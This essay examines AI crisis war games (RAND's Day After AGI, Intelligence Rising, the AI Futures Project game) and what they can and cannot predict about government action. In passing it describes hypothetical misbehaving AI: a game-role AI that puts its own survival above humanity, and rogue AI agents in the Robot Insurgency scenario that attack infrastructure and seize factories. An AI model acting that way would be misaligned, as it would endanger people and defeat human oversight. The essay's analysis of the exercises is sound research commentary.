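# What war games can and cannot show about how governments would act in an AGI crisis

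## War games and the exercises that have simulated an AGI crisis

A war game is an exercise in which people take assigned roles in an invented conflict or crisis and make decisions that affect what happens next. Armed forces have long trained officers this way, and in the 1960s analysts used games to think through nuclear catastrophe. Since 2017 researchers have adapted the method to artificial intelligence. Players in these games act as presidents, intelligence officials or heads of AI companies and work through the arrival of AI systems that match or surpass human beings. Think tanks, university researchers and a forecasting group have built such games, and some governments and AI companies now hold their own exercises.

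The people in the assigned roles are the players. A facilitator presents the scenario, leads the discussion and often decides the results of the players' moves, which game designers call adjudication. If the team playing the United States orders a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre, for example, someone has to decide whether the attack works, whether China finds out who was behind it and how much time the United States gains. Designers can settle these questions by written rules, dice, expert judgement or a mixture. A run is one playing of a game by one group.

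### Kinds of war game

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts war games by size, measured by how long they take to prepare and play. The smallest is the decision game, which British forces used in the Second World War. In an hour or two, players read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do and explain their reasoning. Their answers usually don't affect how the story continues, so a decision game needs little or no adjudication.

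A tabletop exercise takes more preparation and usually lasts a few hours. Players talk through their response to a prepared scenario, and one facilitator can normally run the exercise and rule on the moves. Full-scale war games last days, sometimes more than a week, and may take a year to plan. They also need many more staff, including a "white cell", a group whose only job is adjudication. Smaller games sometimes use a white cell too, to keep players from doubting the facilitator's rulings.

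The MIT Security Studies Program's *Flagship Games* describes one of the larger war games, a two-day exercise in June 2023 in which thirty experts played nearly a dozen countries in a crisis over Taiwan. The programme and the Washington think tank CSIS also added nuclear weapons to an existing war game about an invasion of Taiwan and ran it 15 times.

Games also differ in how much their designers decide in advance. In a loosely structured tabletop exercise, a player may propose almost anything, and the facilitator decides the result on the spot. In a more rule-based game, the designers have written down what each side owns, what resources an action uses and how to work out its result. The AI games vary along this range, and most of them are called "tabletop exercises".

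### AGI and what a crisis over it might be

A working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though people who run the games acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a definition. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that some definitions require human-level performance on every intellectual task, while others depend on how quickly the system could reach superhuman ability. The definition affects play because a minister who thinks AGI means a system as capable as a very good office worker faces a different problem from one who thinks it means a system that will soon be more capable than the whole ministry.

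Researchers call AI that far surpasses human ability superintelligence, and the period in which AI moves from roughly human level to superintelligence the takeoff. They disagree about how fast it would be. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out five paths that AI might follow up to 2030. On the first, progress stalls and systems in 2030 are barely better than today's. The second is a plateau, and the third is continued fast progress. On the fourth, progress accelerates, possibly because AI does more and more of the work of AI research, and reaches AGI by 2030. On the fifth, many AGI systems run in parallel and produce still faster advances, until AI far surpasses people at most or all cognitive tasks.

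The speed matters to governments because it could turn a small gap into a decisive lead, an advantage from AI so large that rivals could neither catch up nor resist. If two states' AI programmes are six months apart and progress is steady, the state behind will have in six months what its rival has now. But if the leader's systems speed up its research tenfold, the leader will make five years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in those six months. This reasoning assumes that AI can speed up research that much and that rivals would stand by while it happened. A player who accepts both assumptions has reason to treat a gap of months as an emergency.

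An AGI crisis between states might begin with an intelligence report that a rival's most advanced AI has started to improve itself rapidly. The report may be wrong or out of date, but if it is right, the government receiving it may have little time to act. It could put more money and computing power into its own programme, offer negotiations, try to sabotage the rival's data centres or threaten force. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a 2025 proposal by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors for a system of deterrence in which states would respond to any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

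Some exercises come close to this pattern. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe a scenario they ran six times. According to Rich Girven of the research organisation RAND, players learn that China has declared a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants Washington's support at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise on AGI in China in which players played the CIA, the State Department, other American bodies and China, and had to work from incomplete and uncertain intelligence.

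Many other AI exercises are about a rogue AI, a pandemic, mass unemployment or criminals with a powerful model. Other states appear in them as suspects, possible partners or bystanders.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" games

RAND, a US non-profit with a long history in defence research, runs a large series of these exercises called "Day After AGI". Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, which brings together the most senior officials who advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests of the office on their name card, but RAND asks for only light role-play, and they need not imitate anyone who has held the post. Some groups play without government roles and draw on their own experience instead.

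The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, they ask questions, and the facilitator takes them through what the United States should want and what it could do. The players are given courses of action, which are response options that the designers wrote but present as the work of the players' fictional staffs. The group then recommends to the president what to do. In turn 2 the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. At the end the facilitator asks them to look back at their first answers. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften it.

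Smith and colleagues describe one scenario, *Robot Insurgency*, in detail. In turn 1, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and similar attacks are being reported around the world. The players have to advise the president before anyone knows who is responsible. Turn 2 takes place a week later, when it has been confirmed that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attacks. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

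RAND sets its games 12 to 18 months in the future and tells players to assume that politics and technology are much as they are today, apart from the changes described in the scenario. Notetakers record the issues most central to the discussion, and the capabilities and "playbooks" (ready-made response plans) that players wish they had. RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs and publish an after-action report.

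The designers write both turns in advance, so a recommendation in turn 1 does not change the events of turn 2, and there is little to adjudicate. RAND calls the format a tabletop exercise, but in this respect it resembles the decision game in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' scheme. It is a borderline case under a strict definition of a war game.

RAND researchers developed an exercise method called "The Day After..." in the 1990s and first applied it to the spread of nuclear weapons and related intelligence problems. They then used it to study attacks through computer networks, a technology that was new to most officials. RAND ran this exercise six times between January and June 1995, after the US Secretary of Defense had set up a board on the subject (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996, *Strategic Information Warfare*). Senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications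 and information industries worked through a conflict, set around 2000, in which Iran threatened Saudi Arabia and fought the United States and its allies partly by attacking their information systems.

The designers revised the exercise between runs, and their successors at RAND still do this. To sharpen the discussion, Smith and colleagues made small changes to the *Robot Insurgency* scenario and its courses of action between its four runs.

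The number of runs has grown quickly. In October 2025 Girven counted 52 across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours in total, which works out at 13 or 14 players a run. RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds". The published after-action reports cover smaller sets. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus leads to a pandemic. The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and RAND colleagues, November 2026), draws on 26 games about economic and social upheaval, played between April 2025 and May 2026. These two reports and those on *Two Moonshots* and *Robot Insurgency* cover 46 runs in total.

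### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising*, which its designers built mainly for teaching, is older than RAND's AI series and much closer to a board game. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, first tried out an AI role-play with two Oxford researchers in July 2017. It had hardly any structure until a five-day design workshop in Oxford gave it rules in 2019. An online version followed during the Covid-19 pandemic. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page now lists five versions for different audiences, including an educational board game.

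Players usually form four teams, two playing states (typically the United States and China) and two playing technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a full game takes four to five hours. The shortened version takes about three.

Each turn, a team chooses up to two "policy actions", which can be anything the players think of, from drafting a law to stealing a rival's research. The limit forces the team to set priorities. The team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart that shows which advances depend on earlier ones. At the top of the tree is what the designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. They prefer this term to AGI because it refers to the technology's effects and leaves open whether a machine resembles a human mind.

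Teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the actions at once. Teams can keep some actions secret, and the facilitator reports the results of those only to the team that took them. The game tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, all of which help determine whether an action succeeds. Luck also affects the outcome. In one version, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a five or a six means success. Later editions added victory conditions for each team, conditions under which everybody loses, and "concerns", which are harmful side effects of AI that players can try to reduce.

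Despite these rules, facilitators still decide a good deal. The rules have no table for determining what happens when a government team announces that it is nationalising a company, and they do not fully determine how safe an advanced AI system is once a team has built it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators have handled both questions somewhat differently from one another. Their paper covers 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. It excludes games that used a "policy tree" of possible measures for governing AI, which the designers introduced in 2023.

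### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. War games were one of the sources for the story. In the group's own game, AI capabilities advance at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, whatever the players expect. The group also drew on tabletop exercises for *AI 2040*, a later scenario in which governments delay superintelligence.

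Steven Adler, an AI researcher, has described a session he took part in. About a dozen people sat around a conference table with a facilitator from the project. One played the US president, another the chief of staff, and one person represented everyone working on AI safety. Each round took 30 minutes and represented a few months, and a game can last six hours or more. Unlike players in RAND's standard format, who all sit on the same committee, these players take on characters with different and possibly opposing aims, and their actions influence how the story ends.

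Adler played the AI. Having a player in this role is the game's most distinctive feature, because in RAND's exercises the AI is part of the scenario and no player speaks for it. Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values, since the designers hold that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. The roll produced an AI that was not malicious but would put its own survival before the good of humanity if it had to choose, though a luckier roll might have produced one that shared human values. The AI became more capable each round, including at training still more powerful systems. Adler admits that a human player cannot come up with the plans of a superintelligence and has to make do with human ones.

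### Exercises in Canada, in Europe and inside AI companies

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, held a day-long workshop in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants, about 30 people, received a background paper beforehand and spent part of the day in breakout groups.

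The organisers called it a scenarios workshop, and it was looser than a war game with turns and moves. It used five scenarios for the world in 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota derived from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier. In the mildest scenario, AI has stalled at about its present level. In another, it is advanced but short of AGI, and society has come to depend on it in fragile ways. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, two or more actors each control a superintelligence. In another, a single actor controls the only one, which is the purest form of a decisive lead. In the last, nobody is in control.

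RAND's European branch took the "Day After" method to Germany, the Netherlands and France, in a programme with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. The threat in the scenario comes from criminals rather than a rival state. They are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has backed and funded the model's developer, so any action against the company is awkward. In turn 2, a competing model appears with the same abilities and few safeguards. It is "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download and run it, so any influence the cabinet had over FlowGPT's developer is now of little use.

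Senior executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also been privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October 2026. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet access or even power and water. They were most concerned about the public and political revolt afterwards, and much of their planning was about educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that might follow.

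OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi mentions no assigned roles, turns or adjudication, so these exercises may be closer to ordinary contingency planning than to a war game. They concern a crisis between the companies and their own country.

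## What a war game can establish and what prediction would require

Girven describes the goal of RAND's AGI exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". But Smith and colleagues also wrote their report for readers who want to understand how the United States might respond to a crisis caused by AI. That is close to offering a forecast, and readers can mistake one aim for the other.

It helps to separate the claims that people draw from a game. Suppose a dozen former officials, playing the Principals Committee, hear that China is close to AGI and advise the president to sabotage Chinese data centres. Someone who reads about the exercise might conclude any of the following:

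1. Sabotage is conceivable. Serious people might propose it in such a crisis.
2. Officials lack something they would need, such as a way to check the intelligence or a plan for Chinese retaliation.
3. Some factor, such as the shortage of time, makes players more willing to choose sabotage.
4. Sabotage is common among players. Most groups that play this scenario would choose it.
5. The US government would probably sabotage the data centres if this happened.

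A single run of a war game can establish that a move is conceivable. Establishing that a government would probably make that move requires other evidence, however many times the game is run.

### Moves that would not occur to the analyst

A single run of a war game can show that a move is conceivable if a player makes it and can explain to people who know the subject why a government might do the same. The player does not need to be typical. But a game in which no player thinks of a move, such as sabotage, does not show that a real cabinet would also fail to think of it.

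The best-known argument for using games this way comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop nuclear crisis games for the Kennedy administration and later won the Nobel Prize. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2020) quotes at length from his 1987 essay on the subject. Schelling agreed that games motivate people and speed up their thinking, but he thought ordinary analysis could fall short even in principle for a different reason, which he called an impossibility theorem. However rigorous or imaginative a person is, he cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Other players can think of some of those things.

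Schelling defended crisis games against a sceptic in 1964, when he, Robert Levine and William Jones sent one another drafts on the subject through RAND's internal mail, according to A Horse of Peas' blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007). Levine thought the exchange was still relevant decades later and republished it as Levine, Schelling and Jones's *Crisis games 27 years later* (1991).

A Horse of Peas (2007) quotes Schelling, who insists that a game must have at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which can listen in on the other's planning or know everything the other has decided. Players then misread one another, bluff and make threats that the other side doesn't recognise, which a single team working together cannot reproduce. Schelling compared the designer to someone who draws a picture with a face hidden in it and has to show it to somebody else to learn how hard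 the face is to find. Similarly, an official who thinks a warning to Beijing is unmistakable could learn whether it is from a separate team playing China.

*Intelligence Rising* meets Schelling's definition because its teams choose their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. RAND's standard AGI exercise does not meet it, because all the players sit on one committee and the designers have written China's moves in advance. RAND researcher Yuna Huh Wong draws a similar distinction in *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), arguing that the more an event reviews one side's internal processes, the closer it is to planning. Members of a single committee can surprise one another, but they will not find out how an adversary with its own plans would read their moves.

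Schelling also noted that players can try out policies they would not yet want to be responsible for proposing seriously. This freedom makes games good for finding new moves, but it also makes a proposal in a game weak evidence that the same person would make it in office.

Levine worried that once people had played through one scenario, it might seem more real to them than the scenarios nobody played, and they might start to treat a plausible event as a probable one. He also expected some readers to mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion if the wording allowed it. Wong, who favours games, sees a similar danger in how absorbing they are. She suggests asking players, straight after a game, what would have to be true for their conclusions to be wrong.

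### Missing information, capabilities and plans

RAND's AGI exercises mainly produce claims about missing capabilities and plans, both those that players ask for and those that the discussion only implies.

In *Robot Insurgency*, players most wanted a quick way to find out who was behind the cyberattack. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and the United States would have to move to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan, whereas if a rogue AI was responsible, Washington would need China's help at once to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both. They also wanted to know which infrastructure to unplug first, and for lack of anything better they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Girven reports that the recurring needs in *Two Moonshots* included credible technical verification, rapid analysis of AI threats and a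 framework for dealing with the leading AI companies.

The 119 participants in the ten *Viral Uplift* exercises gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, according to Shenk and colleagues. Other proposals included monitoring the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons and strengthening intelligence and counterintelligence. Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI merely amplified existing biological threats or changed them fundamentally, and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

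In nearly all of the 26 games about economic and social upheaval, players from government, business and civil society warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that such displacement could overwhelm existing safety nets. Their broader headline finding is that economic and social disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has.

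Some of these gaps are more persuasive because they recur across very different crises. Players wanted rapid technical assessment of AI systems both when a company claimed to have built AGI and when unknown attackers had taken over robots. But the exercises are designed to draw out such wishes, so we would expect every group to have some. It is also unsurprising that people who have just spent two hours on a pandemic rank biological surveillance first. The same people might have ranked cyberdefence first after *Robot Insurgency*.

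Confirming a gap requires checking outside the game that the government lacks the capability and that having it would help. Players may not know about a secret programme or a plan in another department's files. The economic finding needs a further check because it includes a forecast about the labour market. Economists would have to estimate how many people might lose their jobs, how quickly, and what unemployment benefits would cost. Agreement among groups is evidence of what they fear and how little they trust the existing tools, but it cannot replace those estimates.

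A list of gaps from a game will also be incomplete. In the RAND commentary, Wong explains that a game follows one path through a crisis, so players do not encounter the problems on other paths. For a full list of an organisation's shortfalls, she recommends structured brainstorming with the people responsible. Repeating RAND's exercises is of limited help because each new group follows the same path, which the designers have fixed.

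Even so, a gap can matter whatever the government would do. If the United States cannot tell who attacked it, that is a problem whether the president is inclined to retaliate or to negotiate. The *Robot Insurgency* players looked for "no-regret" steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Some preparation is therefore possible without prediction. But no government can prepare equally for a pandemic, a robot insurgency and mass unemployment, and choosing among them requires some estimate of how likely each one is, which the exercises do not provide.

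### Factors that change what players choose

Smith and colleagues found that players favoured incompatible responses depending on who they believed was behind the attack. Attribution may well change decisions, but the game does not establish that it does. Every group received the same unexplained attack in turn 1, and players then said what they would do if the culprit were China, terrorists or an AI. People sometimes wrongly predict how they would act in situations they have not faced. In turn 2, players learned that AI agents were responsible, but by then the agents had also spread around the world and begun to take over factories, so any change in the players' advice could have been due to any of these developments.

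To test whether players' decisions depend on who caused the crisis, researchers would tell some groups that China was responsible and others that a rogue AI was, and keep everything else the same. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) say this kind of test needs a comparison group, repeated runs and random assignment of players to the versions. They distinguish games for teaching, games for exploring a problem and games for analysis, which collect data to answer a specific question. They think people often confuse exploration with analysis. They write that a game played only once yields at best one potential future and gives no reason to think it is the most likely one.

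These complaints date back to at least 1971, when Shubik and Brewer, in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, reported the argument that free-form games were unscientific because nobody could replicate them. They also noted that games with rigid rules often lacked substance and ruled out interesting alternatives. Niblack and Kanter (1990), in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, described a crisis game that researchers could rerun with different values for key variables.

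Ellie Bartels, in *Building Better Games for National Security Policy Analysis* (2020), divides policy games into four types according to the information they generate:

- System exploration games bring out how experts think a problem works: who matters in it, and what affects what.
- Alternative conditions games compare what players decide when the designer changes the circumstances.
- Innovation games look for new options.
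- Evaluation games judge a proposed option against a standard of success.

None of the four types is designed to forecast what a government will do. RAND's AGI exercises fit best under system exploration, with some innovation when players work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Smith and colleagues adjusted the *Robot Insurgency* scenario between runs, which was reasonable for that purpose because each change sharpened the next discussion. The same changes would be a flaw in an alternative conditions game, since a researcher could no longer tell whether the factor under study or the edits caused a difference between two groups.

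### How many runs it takes

To claim that a move is common or rare among players, a researcher has to count. Suppose that no group in a set of runs chooses sabotage. If *p* is the share of all such groups that would choose it, the chance that one run passes without sabotage is 1 − *p*. For *n* independent runs the chance is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, researchers rule out any value of *p* that would make such a result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper bound:

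*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Exercise | Runs | Upper bound on the frequency of a move that never appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Robot Insurgency* | 4 | 53% |
| *Two Moonshots* | 6 | 39% |
| *Viral Uplift* | 10 | 26% |
| *Intelligence Rising* | 43 | 7% |

After four runs without sabotage, half of all such groups could still choose it. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 such runs, and below 1% takes 299. The 26 economic games don't belong in the table, because they used two scenarios and a move may be natural in one and pointless in the other.

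The same arithmetic gives a lower bound for something that happens in every run. In all four *Robot Insurgency* runs, players debated who was responsible for the attack. The 95% lower bound on how often such groups would do so is 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. A split result is even less informative. If two groups out of four choose sabotage, a standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the true share.

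After-action reports often give no counts. Smith and colleagues, for example, write that "many participants" thought current capabilities were insufficient, which is too vague to calculate a frequency from. They are waiting to look for trends until they have enough runs of a single scenario.

The four *Robot Insurgency* groups had 50 members between them, but they provide only four observations, because each committee makes its recommendation to the president as a group. The members of a group are also not independent of one another. They heard the same briefing, answered the same facilitator and argued with one another, and one respected former official may have won over the whole table. Counting them as 50 independent observations would wrongly lower the bound from 53% to 6%.

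Even when researchers count individual opinions, they have to allow for similarity among answers from the same group. Survey statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the group size and *ρ* measures how alike its members' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). *Viral Uplift* had about 12 players a run. If *ρ* were 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, its 119 participants would provide about as much information as 18 independent people. Designers could get closer to independent answers by collecting them privately in writing before the discussion starts. But those answers would measure the opinions people held beforehand, and a committee may reach a different conclusion.

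The figures in the table are too favorable, because the formula assumes independent runs of an identical game, and both *Robot Insurgency* and *Intelligence Rising* varied somewhat from run to run.

Even if the runs were perfectly uniform, *p* would be a frequency among groups recruited in the same way and playing the same scenario, with the same options and the same kind of facilitator. If the designers left a move off the list of options, it might never appear in a thousand runs, yet a real government could still choose it. More runs give a more precise estimate of how players behave in that game, but they don't directly measure how states would behave.

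### From players to governments

Inferring how states would act from how players act depends on external validity, the degree to which a result from a game or experiment holds outside it. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games can help with this inference. Political scientists often study events that are rare or hard to observe, and new games or archived records of past ones give them some evidence. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues see the method's strength as its ecological validity, the extent to which people behave under test conditions as they do in the real world.

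They give four reasons. Games immerse people more deeply than surveys. Elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than ordinary survey samples do. Players also interact, as officials do, and face the consequences of their own decisions.

The AI games have these advantages to very different degrees. RAND's exercises have recruited current and former officials, and the players interact. But the role-play is light, and what players recommend in turn 1 has no consequences for them in turn 2. Players of *Intelligence Rising* do face the results of their choices, but its designers made it mainly for teaching.

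Tecott (2022) points out in *Article Review 157*, a largely admiring review of the article, that this difference in purpose matters. A teacher who wants students to take the danger of escalation seriously may design a game, or decide the results of moves, so that escalation happens. If a researcher later counted the escalations in the records, the count would partly reflect the teacher's intentions.

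Tecott's main objection is that being more realistic than a survey is a low standard. Games may well meet it and still not be realistic enough to support conclusions about governments, especially when the real decision could kill millions of people. She adds that a finding from one scenario may not hold in another, and that players may portray an adversary badly. Both points apply to AGI games, in which Americans may have to guess how Beijing would react to a technology that does not yet exist.

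After RAND ran three games about invented European crises, Averch and Lavin concluded in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (1964) that such games "do not serve predictive purposes", though they are useful for finding research needs and generating hypotheses to test by other means. Players usually lack the information and experience of the officials they represent, particularly foreign ones. Teams in a game have far less structure than a government. A decision in a game takes effect automatically, whereas in Washington even a president's decision can be resisted, delayed or diverted.

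This last difference matters a great deal in RAND's AGI exercises, because their players advise a president who is not in the room. To predict US action from the committee's recommendation, a forecaster would need to know whether the president would accept the advice and whether the agencies would carry it out.

Levine raised similar doubts in the 1964 exchange, complaining of "ersatz people", players who differ from those they represent, and "ersatz history", scenarios that depart too far from the present. Jones replied that a designer could get a useful scenario for three or four years ahead by starting from today's newspapers and adding only tomorrow's equipment. He expected the Arab-Israeli conflict and the quarrel over Cyprus to last, and they did. RAND's AGI scenarios similarly combine present-day politics with a new technology. But Jones relied on old quarrels between familiar parties,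 and he claimed only limited confidence in the method. In an AGI crisis, the technology is the most uncertain part, and it might change the politics within weeks.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise researchers to use games to explain outcomes and to aim for realism rather than prediction. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of war games, takes the same position. Tecott finds this advice hard to reconcile with the rest of Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' article. She suggests that if researchers can learn from games what causes people to act as they do, their predictions should improve, at least in terms of probability.

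Tecott has a point, and it matters which result a researcher applies to real governments. Suppose real cabinets would order sabotage 10% of the time on weak intelligence and 30% of the time on firm intelligence, and that players, who have nothing at stake, order it 20 percentage points more often in both cases. The games would then show 30% and 50%. They would correctly show that firm intelligence raises the frequency by 20 points, but both frequencies would be too high, and the first would be three times the real one. If the games distort both versions equally, a finding about what changes decisions can hold for real governments even when a finding about how often people make those decisions does not. The games alone cannot establish whether the distortion is equal.

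To justify a forecast based on a war game, researchers would need a track record. In each of many cases, they would have to define the move they want to predict before the first run, turn the results into a probability, and compare it with a real decision that the players could not have known about. They would then have to check whether the games did better than a simpler method, such as asking a few experts. Researchers have tried something like this with role-play and other kinds of conflict. No government has yet faced the kind of AGI crisis these games portray, so there are no real decisions to compare the results with.

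## Who the players are and whom they stand for

There has been no real AGI crisis to check the games against. Anyone who treats them as evidence about governments therefore has to rely heavily on the players, and hope that people who know how the US government works will do in a game roughly what the government would do in a real crisis.

The players in a war game are the people who accepted the organisers' invitation. They tend to be people who work on AI or security, know somebody at the organising institution and have time to take part. In a real crisis, a handful of particular people decide, and they reached their posts by winning an election, earning a president's trust or rising through the Chinese Communist Party.

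Even a perfect sample of senior officials might not show how a particular president would act. Suppose 30 out of every 100 officials would order sabotage on a given set of facts. A forecaster who doesn't know who will be president could reasonably start from 30%. But one president might be almost sure to order it and another almost sure to refuse, and 30% would be badly wrong for both. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, two Soviet officers whose personal decisions during the Cold War probably prevented a nuclear conflict. Even a large survey of their fellow officers could have been a poor guide to what either man would do.

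### Who sat on RAND's committees

Smith and colleagues publish a breakdown of the players in their four runs of *Robot Insurgency*, so we can see how closely each group resembled the Principals Committee it was playing.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
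| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places. Even the seven "principals" may not have held the posts the game is about. The highest rank Smith and colleagues mention among the former officials is deputy secretary, but the Principals Committee brings together the secretaries themselves, and deputies have a separate committee one level down. The after-action report's text also reads as if every group had at least one former principal, but the table shows none in run 3.

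The four groups were very different. Everyone in run 4 was a current or former official. In run 3, eleven of the twelve players were analysts, nine of them junior. There is therefore only one observation of how a group of experienced officials responds to a robot insurgency. Smith and colleagues pool all four runs. For example, they note that players in two runs discussed how the public would react, but they do not say which two, so a reader cannot tell whether this was a concern of former officials, junior analysts or both.

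The RAND team first looked for officials whose current or last office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added officials from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people whom other invitees recommended, policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people suggested by RAND's own AI experts. The serving officials came from the departments of Defense (now also called War), State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Most were civil servants, some in mid-level jobs. The former officials had worked under several administrations and generally had at least five years' experience making senior decisions or carrying them out. The team chose analysts for their familiarity with AI and its consequences for national security.

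Most of these routes favour people who already take an interest in AI. This keeps the discussion well informed, but presidents rarely choose a Treasury secretary for an interest in AI, and some officials in a real crisis might be hearing the basic ideas for the first time. A committee recruited the way RAND's was may also expect faster progress in AI than a typical cabinet would.

Players were told to role-play only lightly, so they did not have to stick to the interests of their office. This widens the gap between the players and the officials they stand for. A junior analyst playing the Treasury secretary could argue for disconnecting the banks if she thought it wise, while a real secretary would have to think about the markets the next morning, the department's lawyers and a president who can dismiss her. Light role-play collects players' own judgement, with an office's concerns in mind.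 That is useful to designers looking for good ideas, but it is weak evidence of what the real official would advise.

### Who plays Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* has a much larger record, and its players are further from government. Five of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on risks from AI. Existing groups arranged to play the other 38 games, usually with 8 to 12 people.

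Half of those 38 groups were university courses, other training courses or student societies. Seven were think tanks or other non-profits, four were AI companies, three were academic groups and two were insurance companies. Government does not appear as a category, though some officials may have played in the remaining three groups or as members of the others.

Groups heard about the game by word of mouth, so the players were socially and geographically clustered. Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden and one each in France and Singapore. Eight were entirely online. None took place in China, although one of the four teams usually plays the Chinese government.

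These players did know about AI. In at least 10 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so. In 14 more, at least a couple of players belonged to one of those groups. So 39 of the 43 games included players with some expertise, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the moves and stories more realistic. That is plausible for the technology, since somebody who trains language models can judge whether a research project would work. But that person has no special insight into what the Chinese leadership would do with the result.

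The facilitators noticed that players' backgrounds affected how they played. People with technical training focused on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance and markets. In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect the players' personal biases or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

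A result can also be more credible when it runs against the sample's known leaning. Many of these players were worried about advanced AI before they played. Yet no team that was ready to deploy radically transformative AI held back because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. Prior worry would have made players more likely to hold back, so it cannot explain this result. Other features of the game might, such as the victory conditions or the fact that teams often reached this point on the final turn. But it is hard to argue that a less worried group would have been more cautious.

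### Outsiders playing Beijing

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China tends to act fairly rationally and consistently in their games to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and is typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. In their example, the Chinese team puts its researchers to work on AI safety and raises the subject with American companies.

The players were mostly Europeans and Americans. The facilitators report that many were much more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, and add that a confident portrayal is not necessarily accurate. Players given the Chinese government and a Chinese technology company often sat together and planned as a single team, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate. They may have been right about how closely the Chinese state and its companies work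 together, or they may just as easily have been acting out a common Western view that China acts as one.

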